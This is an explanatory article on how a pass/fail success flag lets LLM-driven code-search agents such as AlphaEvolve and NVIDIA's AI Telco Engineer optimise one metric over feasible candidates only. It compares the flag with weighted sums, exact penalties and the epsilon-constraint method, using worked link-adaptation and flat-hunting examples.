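# Using a success flag to make an agent optimise one metric over feasible solutions only

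## Agents that improve a solution by repeated scoring

A success flag is a pass/fail output that an automated evaluator attaches to each solution an AI agent submits for scoring. It is useful in the common case where the agent has to maximise or minimise one metric while meeting several requirements. For example, a sorting routine should run fast, but it also has to sort correctly and fit in the available memory. If the evaluator fails every routine that breaks a requirement, only the routines that work are ranked by speed. The main alternative is to combine speed, correctness and memory use into one weighted sum.

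In these agents, a large language model writes a solution, software runs it and measures the result, and the measurement feeds into the next attempt. Google DeepMind's FunSearch did this in 2023 with single functions of up to ten or twenty lines, and took millions of samples from its model. Its successor AlphaEvolve edits whole files, up to hundreds of lines, and needs only thousands of samples, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve*. Early on, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting on a method from 1969. Any Google Cloud customer can now run AlphaEvolve on their own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

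### The propose-and-score loop

A *candidate* is one solution that the agent submits, such as a program, a design or a list of settings. The *evaluator* is the program that runs the candidate and returns its results. One of those results is the *primary metric*, the single number that the agent has to raise or lower and that determines how candidates rank.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain the loop by comparing it with local search, an older technique. Suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but with no triangles and no closed loops of four links. Local search starts with a random network, adds or removes a link, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats until no change helps. AlphaEvolve takes the same kind of step, but it changes programs that build networks. The LLM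 gets a program that already does fairly well and writes a variant of it, and the evaluator runs the variant and scores the resulting network. Each step takes vastly more computation than adding a link, because it needs a call to an LLM. But the variants are not random, and the search can often work with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

The user writes the evaluator before the run starts. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* requires that code compute the score, never the LLM or a person, and that the same candidate always get the same score. But Novikov and colleagues let a separate LLM grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as the simplicity of a program. In either case, the model that proposes candidates should have no way to change how they are scored. In a Google tutorial on packing circles into a square, markers in the code show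 which part the model may rewrite, and the scoring function and the checks for overlapping circles are outside that part.

Evaluation can be slow. Novikov and colleagues found it practical to spend around 100 hours of computing on one candidate, spread over many machines. Google Cloud recommends keeping each evaluation to about ten minutes or less so that the loop keeps making progress.

### A controller with a population, or one agent with a tool

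In AlphaEvolve, a controller picks the starting point for each new attempt, using conventional code with its own selection rules. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, also use such a controller.

These systems keep a *population*, a store of past candidates and their results. Each round, the controller draws a *parent* from the population, along with a few other programs as inspiration, and builds a prompt from these programs and their results. The LLM replies with an edit to the parent. The controller applies the edit, the evaluator runs the new program, and the program is added to the population with its results, so it can be a parent in a later round. According to *EvoMaestro* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), all existing systems for evolving programs with LLMs share this cycle, which repeats until it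 reaches a time limit, a maximum number of candidates or a target score.

The agent typically favours high-scoring programs when it chooses a parent, and a setting controls how strongly. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes one option, in which a program's chance of selection is proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its rank. With three programs and α = 1, the chances are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, or about 55%, 27% and 18%. With α = 0 every program has the same chance, and as α grows the chance of selecting the current best approaches 1. Weaker programs keep some chance because they may contain an idea that a later program needs.

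An agent may not keep every candidate. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve puts a program back in its store only if it is both top-ranked and correct. A round can also produce more than one candidate. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ask the LLM for several different programs in one reply, and for more when the search has stalled.

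The other form of the loop has no controller. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a single LLM agent a set of tools, including the evaluator, and let it run the search. Their system, ReASearch, decides when to run the evaluator, which earlier candidate to return to and when to stop exploring. During the run, it keeps a file of what worked, what failed and what to try next. In the tasks on prompts and programs, over 70% of its tool calls ran Python code it had written to analyse the problem or its own earlier results.

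ReASearch, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, packed 26 circles into a square with a total radius of 2.636 in at most 500 calls to the evaluator. AdaEvolve, which has an external controller, reached 2.630 with the same model and budget. This small gap is enough to show that the loop can work without a controller. Some systems combine the two approaches. In *The AI Telco Engineer* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026), one LLM gives ideas to twenty agents, each of which calls the evaluator itself.

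### What ranks a candidate and what the model reads

The agent uses some of the evaluator's results to rank the candidates, which determines which ones survive and become parents. It also puts some results in the prompt, where they can influence what the LLM writes next. The same number can be used for either purpose or both.

When an agent keeps a population of solutions, the ranking is mechanical and easy to distinguish from the feedback given to the LLM. ShinkaEvolve separates the two most clearly. According to Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* documentation, the evaluator returns a field called `combined_score`, which the system uses to rank programs. The `public` field holds other measurements that the system may use in its prompts, and the `private` field holds measurements that stay out of them. Another field holds written feedback, which reaches the LLM only if the user switches it on.

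AlphaEvolve's original prompts gave the LLM more information. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt for a program that trains an image classifier lists three numbers above the source code: an accuracy of 0.862, a second score of 0.387, and the average of the two. For the commercial version, Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* separates `scores`, the numbers that the system maximises, from `insights`, short texts that go to the LLM. OpenEvolve has a similar separate channel for warnings and error output. A failure trace, the text that comes back with a failed candidate, is only for the LLM to read and cannot raise the candidate's rank, however informative it is.

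With a single agent, the model that reads the results also does much of the ranking, so the two roles are less distinct. When ReASearch works on prompts, its last step is to choose a final prompt, or write a new one, based on the whole run. Li and colleagues saw cases where this prompt did better on the final test than the one with the highest score on the validation examples, which are set aside for comparing candidates. The agent sees only the overall accuracy on those examples, with no detail on individual questions, which makes it harder to tailor a prompt to them.

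A controller whose code excludes failed candidates from its ranking enforces the requirement every time. An agent that does its own ranking receives the failure as one more piece of information and may keep developing the failed candidate, which could waste effort or be exactly the right move. Its final answer is guaranteed to meet the requirement only if something outside the agent checks it.

### Objective, constraint and feasible set

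Take a couple looking for a flat. They want as much floor space as they can get, and they can pay at most €1,500 a month. Floor space is their *objective*, the thing that the primary metric measures. The limit on rent is a *constraint*, a requirement that every acceptable flat has to meet, and €1,500 is its *threshold*. All the flats at or below €1,500 make up the *feasible set*. Write x for a flat, f(x) for its floor space, g(x) for its rent and c for the threshold, and the couple's problem is to

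maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c.

Suppose the market offers four flats: 80 m² for €1,700, 65 m² for €1,450, 55 m² for €1,200 and 50 m² for €1,300. The 80 m² flat is excluded despite its size because its rent is over the limit. The 65 m² flat wins because it is the largest of the rest. It would also have won at €900 or €1,500, since rent only determines whether a flat is eligible.

The formula covers most of what people ask of an agent. With several constraints, each has its own g and c, and the feasible set contains only the candidates that meet all of them. An "at least" requirement needs a change of sign, so "accuracy of at least 0.9" becomes −accuracy ≤ −0.9. An objective that should be minimised also needs a change of sign. For example, Google Cloud tells users to submit a delay in milliseconds as a negative number because AlphaEvolve only maximises. In the network problem, f is the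 number of links, and the two constraints limit the number of triangles and the number of four-link loops, each with a threshold of zero.

The couple looking for a flat can read the rent off the advertisement, but nobody has a list of all possible programs with their running times and error rates. So the agent usually finds out whether a candidate is feasible by submitting it. Yang and colleagues' eight test tasks use typical evaluators, which check that the candidate is feasible or correct and return one objective value.

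A candidate is *Pareto-optimal* if no other candidate is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. The first three flats are Pareto-optimal, but the fourth is not, because the 55 m² flat is larger and cheaper.

The Pareto-optimal candidates form the Pareto frontier, and a threshold selects one point on it. Rent limits of €1,200, €1,450 and €1,700 would select the three flats in turn. Google Cloud suggests tracing the frontier this way, by solving the problem at several constraint levels. AlphaEvolve can also work on the frontier directly. If the evaluator returns several scores, AlphaEvolve keeps the Pareto-optimal programs and can draw parents from them. Google Cloud advises a limit of three to five scores, because with more, almost every program is unbeaten on at least one score and the search loses direction.

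Novikov and colleagues often got better results on their target metric when they optimised for others as well, so extra scores can help even a user who cares about only one. They guess that programs which excel in different ways lead to more varied prompts, which in turn produce more varied ideas. If that is right, information beyond the primary metric has some value to the search, and a scheme that discards it may lose that value.

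### Searching with a fixed model, and training one

None of these searches requires changing the LLM's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour (unrelated to the weights in a weighted sum). A search with a fixed model changes the text in the prompt and the contents of the store instead. Lange and colleagues class the method as test-time compute, which means extra computing when the model is used. ShinkaEvolve also tracks which of several LLMs has produced the best improvements and uses that one more often, but it doesn't change the LLMs themselves.

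Reinforcement learning, or training a model on a reward, also scores many attempts at a task, but it produces a changed model, whereas a search produces a good candidate. An evaluator gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. The change can carry over to tasks the evaluator never scored. A search leaves the model unchanged, so if its store and notes are deleted, the next run starts from the same point as the first.

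Training and search also use failures differently. Reward training usually adjusts the model using only the reward, and many methods rely on comparing attempts with one another. If every attempt in a batch fails and earns the same reward, such a method can't learn from that batch. An LLM in a search can read the error message from a single failure and correct the fault on its next try. Training results with pass/fail rewards, whether good or bad, are therefore only indirect evidence about an agent that searches with fixed weights.

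## What a success flag is and how it encodes a constraint

In the AI Telco Engineer, NVIDIA's system for designing mobile-network algorithms, an evaluator returns a success flag and a primary metric for every candidate. It can also return auxiliary information, such as further measurements, if the user wants it. The system ranks candidates by the primary metric alone and uses the auxiliary information only as feedback for the agent.

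A success flag would be useful even without constraints, because LLMs often write code that crashes or returns its output in the wrong form, and a program that crashed has no metric to rank. Aït Aoudia and colleagues also let the evaluator report a failure when a program runs without error but a secondary measurement crosses its threshold. The user adds this rule with one more if-statement in the evaluator. The agents can run the evaluator but can't edit it, so they can't remove the rule.

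In this first version, from April 2026, a failed run returns an error trace or a diagnostic message to help the agent correct its code. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version from July. The first line of its output is either the word SUCCESS with two numbers, the metric and a measure of complexity, or the word FAILURE alone, so that line gives no number for ranking a failed candidate.

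Each agent edits a draft file and keeps its best program in a second file. In the April version, the agent's instructions tell it to overwrite the saved program only when a draft achieves a new best metric. An agent could still save a failing draft by mistake. The system evaluates the saved program again at the end, which would expose the mistake but wouldn't restore the overwritten program. In the July version, the system updates the saved program itself.

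### Choosing a transmission rate under an error limit

Only one task in the April paper, link adaptation, has an explicit constraint on a secondary measurement. Before a mobile network sends each block of data, a controller chooses how densely to pack it. Dense packing delivers more data when the signal is good, but more blocks fail to arrive when the signal is poor. The primary metric is *spectral efficiency*, the data delivered per second for each hertz of radio spectrum. The constraint is on the *block error rate*, the share of blocks that fail to arrive. *Agentic AI for Wireless Research* (Cammerer, 2026) shows part of the prompt, in which the goal is the highest spectral efficiency with a long-term block error rate of at most 10%.

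The setting with the highest spectral efficiency can break the limit on lost blocks. Suppose one setting carries 4 bits per unit of spectrum and loses 5% of its blocks, while another carries 5 bits and loses 20%. The 5-bit setting delivers 4.0 bits on average and the 4-bit setting only 3.8, so a search on spectral efficiency alone would choose the 5-bit setting, even though it loses too many blocks.

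The controller has to do this without a measurement of the signal strength, using only its past settings and a record of which blocks arrived. *SALAD*, another NVIDIA algorithm for the problem, uses the same feedback to steer the error rate towards a target. The AI Telco Engineer's evaluator instead treats 10% as a ceiling, so a controller that loses 3% of its blocks and one that loses 9.9% both pass.

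To test a controller, the evaluator replays 50 trajectories, which are records of how the signal changes as a phone moves through a simulated Munich at 3 to 14 metres per second. Each trajectory has 3,000 time slots of half a millisecond. In every slot, the evaluator looks up the chance of losing a block at that signal strength and setting, and draws at random whether the block arrives. In outline, it works like this:

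```
evaluate(controller):
    for each of the 50 trajectories:
        run the controller for 3,000 slots
        record its error rate and spectral efficiency
    if the code crashed or the time ran out:
        return FAILURE, error trace
    over_limit = number of trajectories with error rate > 10%
    info = error-rate statistics, over_limit
    if over_limit > 0:
        return FAILURE, info
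    return SUCCESS, average spectral efficiency, info
```

The objective is an average over the trajectories, but the constraint applies to each one separately. If SE_i(x) and BLER_i(x) are the spectral efficiency and block error rate of controller x on trajectory i, the problem is to

maximise (1/50) · Σ SE_i(x) subject to max_i BLER_i(x) ≤ 0.10.

This is much stricter than a limit on the average error rate. With one block per slot, 10% allows 300 lost blocks on a trajectory. A controller that loses 301 on one trajectory and 200 on each of the other 49 fails, although its overall error rate is only about 6.7%. (Since the losses are random, the same controller might pass on another run.)

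After a failure, the agent gets error-rate statistics across all trajectories and the number of trajectories over the limit. It can therefore distinguish a controller that failed on one trajectory from one that failed on forty, even though both have the same flag. Collecting this information takes some extra computing time, because an evaluator that returned only the flag could stop at the first trajectory over 10%.

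Aït Aoudia and colleagues ran the search once with GPT 5.4 and once with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weights model. Each run had ten rounds of twenty agents, with twenty minutes per agent. They then tested the best controller from each run on 50 new trajectories from the same simulated city. Their baseline was outer loop link adaptation, a standard method that raises its signal estimate after each block that arrives and lowers it after each loss. They tuned the baseline for the highest spectral efficiency that met the limit on all of the evaluator's trajectories, so it had the same objective and constraint as the agents.

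| Controller | Spectral efficiency (bit/s/Hz) | Difference from baseline | Trajectories within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from GPT 5.4 | 3.5370 | +3.43% | 50 of 50 |
| Tuned baseline | 3.4196 | – | 50 of 50 |
| Best from GPT-OSS 120B | 3.3976 | −0.64% | 50 of 50 |

An agent searching under a success flag can beat a well-tuned conventional method and still meet the constraint on new data. It can also fall slightly short, as the run with GPT-OSS 120B did. According to Cammerer, the winning result took 8 hours and cost $100. The paper doesn't give error rates for the three controllers on the new trajectories, so it isn't clear how close each came to the 10% limit.

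A pass also covers only the conditions the evaluator simulates. Each simulated trajectory lasts 1.5 seconds, but a real connection can last much longer. When an agent converted the controller into a plugin for OpenAirInterface, open-source software for running a 5G network, it limited the feedback history to 64 observations. According to Cammerer's slides, the search had never tested the original algorithm on long histories.

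### What the experiments leave untested

The link-adaptation result doesn't show how much the flag contributed. The prompt also states the 10% limit, and both winning controllers include it in their code, which either model might have written from the prompt alone. The GPT-OSS 120B controller uses only settings with an expected error rate of at most 10%. If no setting qualifies, it switches to a pessimistic estimate of the signal and subtracts another 0.5 decibels for safety. The GPT 5.4 controller picks the densest setting that meets the limit at the estimated signal strength, and lowers that estimate by 0.95 decibels while it has fewer than five observations.

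A comparison run could have answered the question, but Aït Aoudia and colleagues report none, either with a weighted sum of spectral efficiency and error rate or with the limit in the prompt and no flag. They also don't report how many candidates broke the limit during the search. If nearly all of them met it from the start, the flag had little effect.

It is also unclear what happens to a run after it fails. In the paper's outline, the search stores every finished solution with its metric and a short summary, then sorts the solutions by metric, with no separate step for failures. A failed solution might be ranked last or left out, which affects whether later rounds can learn from it.

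The other two tasks in the April paper are about channel estimation, or working out how the radio channel has distorted a signal. Their primary metric compares the block error rate with the rate under perfect knowledge of the channel, and the flag mainly shows whether the code ran. When the agents had no statistics about the channel, the best program from each model clearly beat a simple baseline. When they had those statistics, the best programs matched a strong classical method and were variations of it.

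In the task without channel statistics, GPT 5.4 wrote code that ran without crashing notably more often than GPT-OSS 120B, but GPT-OSS 120B found the better program. The researchers suggest this was because GPT 5.4 responded more slowly and its agents took about 22.5% fewer steps in the time available.

### The flag as a formula

A success flag turns a problem with constraints into one without them. Let f(x) be the primary metric of candidate x, which the agent has to maximise, and let Ω be the feasible set. The search then maximises

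F(x) = f(x) if x is in Ω, and F(x) = −∞ otherwise.

For a metric that the agent has to minimise, the penalty is +∞. Breaking one constraint has the same effect as breaking five.

If at least one candidate is feasible, the best candidate under F is the best feasible candidate under f. Every feasible candidate has a finite score, which is higher than the −∞ given to infeasible ones, so the best candidate under F must be feasible. F equals f for feasible candidates, so that candidate is also the best of them under f. For the couple with a rent limit of €1,500, the four flats score −∞, 65, 55 and 50, so the 65 m² flat is again the best.

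Programmers often replace −∞ with an ordinary number, such as zero. Zero works as a failure score when the metric is an accuracy, but not when working programs have negative scores. For example, Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to submit delays as negative numbers. A working program with a delay of 12 milliseconds then scores −12, so a broken program with a score of zero ranks above it.

Giving a failed program a very low score keeps it from being chosen as the winner, but can still distort the choice of parents. In the ShinkaEvolve example, three programs had chances of about 55%, 27% and 18% of being chosen as a parent. If the third program failed, ranking it last would leave it with its 18% chance, while removing it before the choice would raise the other two to 67% and 33%.

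The distortion can be worse when the chance of drawing an algorithm depends on its score. The July version of the AI Telco Engineer, by Aït Aoudia and colleagues, draws some earlier algorithms at random to inspire new ideas. The chance of drawing an algorithm is proportional to exp(−g/T), where g is the gap between the algorithm's metric and the best one in the pool, divided by the largest gap in the pool, and T is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours good algorithms.

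Suppose the pool has three algorithms with errors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and T is 0.5. Their chances of being selected are about 57%, 35% and 8%. Now add a failed algorithm with a stand-in error of one million. Dividing by the largest gap, which is now about one million, shrinks the other three gaps to almost nothing. The three working algorithms now have about a 32% chance each, so the system no longer favours the better ones. To avoid this, a system has to keep the flag separate from the metric and remove failed candidates before it calculates the chances.

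### Earlier versions of the rule

The idea is much older than LLM agents. Evolutionary computation, which improves a population of solutions through random variation and selection, has long used a *death penalty* that removes every infeasible solution. Michalewicz's *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* describes it as a popular option and the simplest one. Coello Coello's *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (2002) groups it with penalty functions, which lower a solution's score for breaking constraints. A large enough penalty has the same effect as rejection because no infeasible solution can survive it.

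According to Michalewicz, the death penalty, which rejects every infeasible solution, can work reasonably well when the feasible set is convex and takes up a reasonable part of the search space, but it has serious limitations elsewhere. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the whole first population is infeasible, rejecting it leaves nothing to improve. Many LLM searches avoid this by starting from a program that already works. The AI Telco Engineer starts with only a description of the task, so its first agents may have to repair several failures before they have any feasible solutions to rank.

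In mathematical optimisation, the same rule is called the *extreme barrier*. Charles Audet and John Dennis use it in *Mesh Adaptive Direct Search Algorithms for Constrained Optimization* (2004). Their method minimises a function by trying points around the current best one. It sets the function to infinity at every infeasible point, then searches as if there were no constraints.

They could prove that this works, under certain conditions, because their method tries an ever denser set of directions as it runs. An older method with a fixed set of directions can get stuck at the edge of the feasible set. Suppose it can move only north, south, east or west, and that north and east are infeasible while south and west make the result worse. A better feasible point may lie to the north-west, but the method never tries that direction. The barrier doesn't indicate which direction to try, so the search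 has to try enough different ones. An LLM's edits may well be varied enough, but no comparable proof covers them.

People who build machine-learning models often apply the rule by hand. Andrew Ng's guide *Machine Learning Yearning* recommends choosing one *optimising* metric and treating the others as *satisficing* metrics, which only need to be good enough. For example, a team might want the most accurate classifier that runs within 100 milliseconds. Running time is the satisficing metric here, like the rent in the search for a flat. A team comparing a handful of finished models can see all their running times and reconsider the limit, whereas an automated search applies it thousands of times, usually with nobody watching.

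### Lexicographic orders, restricted searches and time limits

A *lexicographic order* ranks candidates by the most important measurement and uses the next one only to break ties, just as the second letter matters in a dictionary only when the first letters match. A success flag fits this description if the first comparison is pass or fail. Comparing the measurement itself first gives a very different result.

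Suppose three controllers have error rates of 2%, 9% and 12%, and spectral efficiencies of 3.1, 3.5 and 3.7. With a limit of 10%, a success flag excludes the controller at 12%, and the one at 9% ranks first because it is the more efficient of the other two. A lexicographic order that puts error rate first ranks the controller at 2% highest. Because two controllers rarely tie exactly, that order would almost always favour the lower error rate, however much efficiency is lost. The threshold lets the search stop reducing the error rate and work on efficiency.

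A success flag treats all infeasible solutions as equally bad. Some methods keep every feasible solution above every infeasible one but also rank the infeasible solutions among themselves. Powell and Skolnick's 1993 method, which Michalewicz describes, orders infeasible solutions by their objective plus a penalty for the size of the violations. This ranking gives the search some direction before it finds a feasible solution, but doesn't guarantee that it will find one. In Michalewicz's experiments, the method often got stuck at an infeasible solution when the feasible set was a small part of the search space.

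Another approach is to generate only feasible candidates. Michalewicz and Janikow did this in 1991 for problems with linear constraints, where the feasible set is convex. Their method starts with feasible solutions and creates new ones in ways that keep them feasible, such as taking a weighted average of two existing solutions. It can't handle feasible sets that aren't convex.

A user can rule out some failures in advance. If a controller must return a whole number from 0 to 27, code that the agent can't change can round and clip whatever it returns. The 10% error limit is harder to build in, because the evaluator has to run the controller to find its error rate. In *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, Le Digabel and Wild (2015) call the first kind of constraint *a priori* and the second kind *simulation*. When a meaningful result depends on an a priori constraint,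 they recommend checking it first so that the solver doesn't run a pointless simulation.

A time limit can also act as an implicit constraint. Every call to the AI Telco Engineer's evaluator has a timeout, mainly so that one slow program can't hold up the search. Aït Aoudia and colleagues point out that it also limits how much computation the algorithms can use. The timeout applies to the whole evaluation, on whatever machine runs it, so a program might fail because the machine was busy, and one that passes may still be too slow for the device it will run on.

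With a time limit, the user can also measure how much time a successful run had left, but not how much more a stopped run needed. Le Digabel and Wild give the example of a simulation that must finish within 10 seconds. If it finishes in 7, the user knows it had 3 seconds to spare, but if the system stops it at 10, the user can't tell whether it needed 11 seconds or a week.

Measuring speed directly is better for a user who cares about it. The July version of the AI Telco Engineer treats complexity as a second objective and looks for the Pareto frontier between error and complexity. Aït Aoudia and colleagues tested this on an equaliser, a program that undoes the distortion of a radio signal, using running time as the measure of complexity. The search reached its lowest error, 0.496 times that of a reference method, by round 9 of 60, and worked mostly on speed after that.

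The program with the lowest error took 5.28 milliseconds. The researchers chose another with a relative error of 0.549 and a time of 2.17 milliseconds, about 3.6 times faster than the strongest conventional method. A success flag with a limit of 3 milliseconds would have excluded the slower program, while a limit of 6 milliseconds would have allowed both without rewarding the faster one for its speed. The user has to set the flag's limit before the run, whereas the frontier lets them choose between error and speed afterwards.

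### One flag for crashes and violations

In the AI Telco Engineer, the same flag covers crashes, output in the wrong form, timeouts and broken constraints. This is enough for ranking, since none of these candidates should win, but the flag doesn't show why a candidate failed. If 60% of candidates fail because of programming errors, the user might switch to a better model or improve the documentation, but if they run properly and break the error limit, the threshold may be too strict or the task too hard.

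For channel estimation, the April paper defines success as running without a crash, so the success rate reflects the model's coding. In link adaptation, a rate based on the flag would count both coding errors and controllers that lose too many blocks as failures. For the July equaliser task, Aït Aoudia and colleagues report 1,890 working programs from 1,920 agents (60 rounds of 32), so nearly every agent finished with a working program. But each agent could call the evaluator many times, and the total doesn't show how many of those calls failed or why.

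Crashes and constraint violations also differ in whether they leave valid measurements. A controller with an error rate of 12% breaks a 10% limit but still has a meaningful spectral efficiency, which the user could look at when deciding whether 10% is the right limit. Le Digabel and Wild call such a constraint *relaxable*, because the measurements are still valid when a candidate breaks it. A requirement that the code must run is *unrelaxable*, since a crashed program has no valid measurements. If the evaluator returns only a failure in both cases, the user loses the spectral efficiency of the controller that ran.

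Similarly, an agent that gets only the flag can't tell whether to fix a typing error or abandon its whole approach. Le Digabel and Wild class a single failure flag with no explanation as a *hidden constraint*, because it doesn't show which requirement the solver broke. In their example, a simulation takes the logarithm of a number x, so it fails unless x is positive. If the problem description includes this requirement, the solver can avoid the failure. Otherwise, it only gets a failure flag for some values of x.

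A documented error code is enough to make the constraint known. An evaluator can return "crashed", "timed out" or "error rate above 10% on 3 trajectories" along with the flag, and still exclude any such candidate from the ranking. The AI Telco Engineer's diagnostic messages already give the agent much of this information. If the system also saved the reason for each failure, the user could count crashes and constraint violations separately after the run.

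## How a success flag differs from a weighted sum

A success flag keeps a constraint out of the score. A weighted sum puts it in, so that a candidate gains points for its primary metric and loses points for its errors. This can change which candidate wins. Take three invented controllers for the link-adaptation task:

| Controller | Block error rate | Spectral efficiency (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|
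| P | 4% | 3.30 |
| Q | 9% | 3.40 |
| R | 14% | 3.60 |

With a limit of 10%, a success flag fails R and ranks Q above P, so Q wins. A weighted sum scores each controller as

efficiency − w × error rate,

where the weight w is the amount of efficiency that one percentage point of errors costs. P scores 3.30 − 4w, Q scores 3.40 − 9w and R scores 3.60 − 14w.

If w is zero, errors don't affect the score and R scores highest. As w grows, R's score falls fastest, and P ties with it at w = 0.03, where both score 3.18. Q scores 3.13 at that weight, which is the closest it comes to the top score. Q needs a weight below 0.02 to beat P and a weight above 0.04 to beat R. No weight meets both conditions, so none selects Q, the controller the user wanted.

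### Why no weight selects Q

On a chart of the three controllers, with error rate along the bottom and efficiency up the side, a straight line from P to R passes through 3.45 at an error rate of 9%. Q lies below it at 3.40. The weighted sum gives the same score to every point along a line with slope w, so the winner is the last controller such a line touches as it moves up the chart. Because Q lies below the line from P to R, the moving line always passes Q before it reaches the last controller, and no weight selects Q. If Q had an efficiency of 3.50 instead, it would lie above the line from P to R, and any weight between 0.02 and 0.04 would select it.

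All three controllers are Pareto-optimal, since each has either fewer errors or a higher efficiency than any other. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard terms *supported* for a Pareto-optimal point that some weighted sum selects and *unsupported* for one that no weighted sum selects. Supported points lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points. P and R are supported, but Q is not. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits Koski in 1985 and Das and Dennis in 1997 with showing that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal points.

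If every weight is positive, the solution with the best weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, according to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). Conversely, each Pareto-optimal point can be found with some set of weights if the achievable results, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set. A collection of separate programs is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

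Missing Q doesn't matter if the user can combine P and R. A network that could use P for half of its blocks and R for the other half would average 9% errors and an efficiency of 3.45, which is better than Q. But missing Q does matter to a user who needs a single program.

The gap also makes the weight hard to tune. Just below 0.03 the winner has 14% errors, and just above it the winner has 4%, so a user who adjusts w to get close to 10% will keep overshooting it. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, describes this tendency to return extreme solutions and says weighted sums are problematic when the shape of the Pareto frontier isn't known in advance. It usually isn't known when an agent starts a run.

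### Moving the threshold instead of the weight

Changing the error limit can select any of the three controllers, just as changing the rent limit selected different flats. A limit from 4% up to just under 9% selects P, one from 9% up to just under 14% selects Q, and one of 14% or more selects R.

This works for any Pareto-optimal candidate if the user sets the limit to that candidate's own error rate. Any other candidate that passes has an equal or lower error rate, so if it were also more efficient, the first candidate would not be Pareto-optimal. With several constraints, the user sets each limit to the candidate's own measurement.

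Yacov Haimes and colleagues introduced this approach in 1971 as the *epsilon-constraint method*, which optimises one measurement while limiting the others, then repeats this with different limits. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that the method reaches every Pareto-optimal trade-off, including those that a weighted sum misses. A run with a success flag is one step of this method, with the limits fixed.

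These results show which candidate ranks first, but the agent still has to find it. An agent using a weighted sum might find Q during a run, and if it stores every candidate's measurements, the user could apply the 10% limit afterwards. But the weighted sum would have favoured parents like P or R throughout the run, so there would probably be fewer candidates near the limit to choose from.

### The price that a threshold implies

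A limit on errors also sets a price on them, though the user never writes it down. Suppose that controllers vary smoothly, and that the highest efficiency available at an error rate of e percent is

3.0 + 0.10e − 0.004e².

At the 10% limit, the best efficiency is 3.60 and the slope of the curve is 0.02, so allowing one more percentage point of errors would add about 0.02 to the efficiency. This slope is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*.

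The curve bends the right way for a weighted sum to work, and with w = 0.02 the highest-scoring solution has exactly 10% errors. A weight of 0.01 gives 11.25% errors, which exceeds the limit, and a weight of 0.03 gives 8.75%, which sacrifices some efficiency. Ramirez and colleagues prove more generally that in a convex problem, the best permitted solution is also a best solution of the weighted sum whose weights are the Lagrange multipliers. The flag and the weighted sum then give the same result, but the user has to know the multiplier, which depends on a curve the search hasn't found yet.

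Without convexity, even the correct multiplier can fail. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε. With ε = 0.6, the best permitted x has a sine of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.8, so the multiplier is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted sum is then cos(x) + 0.75 sin(x), which equals 1.25 at the correct answer, 1.00 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = π/2. The correct answer is the worst point in the range because the sum is highest there. Minimising the sum with any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the constraint, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where cos(x) is highest.

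With only a few candidates, the efficiency gained per percentage point depends on how far the user raises the limit. In the first example, raising it from 10% to 13% gains nothing, while raising it to 14% makes R feasible and adds 0.20 to the efficiency. This is an increase of about 6%, or 0.05 for each extra percentage point. After a run, a user can measure this gain by ranking the stored candidates again at a few nearby limits, and may decide that the original limit reduced efficiency too much.

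### Charging only for the violation

A weighted sum fails to select Q partly because it keeps rewarding P for going further below 10% than the user asked. A different penalty charges only for errors above the limit:

efficiency − w × max(0, error rate − 10).

P now scores 3.30 and Q scores 3.40, whatever the weight. R is 4 points over the limit and scores 3.60 − 4w, so Q has the highest score once w exceeds 0.05. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism of weighted sums.

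A penalty is *exact* if some finite weight gives the same best solutions as the constraint itself. The idea goes back to Eremin and Zangwill, according to Jiao, Phạm and Nguyen (2025), in *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets*, who prove when it works. Let f* be the best value among feasible candidates, and let v(x) be a measure of violation that is zero for feasible candidates and positive for all others. For an objective that the agent has to maximise, the penalty is exact if and only if there is a constant c for which

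c × v(x) ≥ f(x) − f* for every candidate x.

For every candidate, c times the violation must be at least as large as the candidate's gain over the best feasible one. Any weight above c then works. R gains 0.20 with a violation of 4 points, so c = 0.05. Jiao and colleagues state the theorem for points in n-dimensional space, but their proof relies only on this inequality, so the reasoning applies to programs too.

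They also show that the condition is equivalent to *calmness*, which requires that loosening the limit never improves the best result by more than a fixed multiple of the amount loosened. Calmness fails if candidates just past the limit are much better than those just inside it. For example, a new controller with 10.1% errors and an efficiency of 3.50 would gain 0.10 with a violation of only 0.1 points, so the weight would have to exceed 1, which is twenty times higher than before. Some weight is always high enough for a finite list of candidates, but an agent keeps inventing new ones, and the user can't know in advance which will have the highest ratio of gain to violation.

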